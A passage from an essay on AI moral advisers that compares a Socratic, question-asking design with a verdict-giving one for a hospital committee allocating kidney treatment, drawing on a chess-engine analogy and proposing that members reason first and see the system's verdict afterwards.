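They prefer a Socratic adviser, an idea from Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers. It asks users for their reasons, points out contradictions and vague terms, and supplies relevant facts. The hospital's system might ask whether the members would accept the survival score if it counted against poor patients, who also tend to have worse chances of survival. If they said no, it could ask what makes kidney disease different.

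Such an adviser could help even if nobody knew whether its moral views were any good, because the members would accept only what they could see for themselves. But that also limits how much they can learn from it. The grandmaster studied her opening for an evening without finding the refutation, so an engine that only asked questions might have left her playing a losing line. A question can also imply its answer fairly clearly, as in "Are you sure you want to turn these patients away?"

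Landes, Voinea and Uszkai judge advisers by whether they improve users' moral motives, and asking questions probably does that better than giving verdicts. But if the aim is to treat patients fairly and the system is known to be more reliable than the committee, withholding its verdict could lead to deaths.

The hospital can get much of the benefit of both designs by using them in the right order. Chess coaches often tell pupils to analyse a position themselves before turning on the engine. The members could likewise write down their own verdicts and reasons, answer the system's questions, and only then see its verdict. When a shortage leaves no time for this, they could follow the verdict first and study the reasons afterwards.
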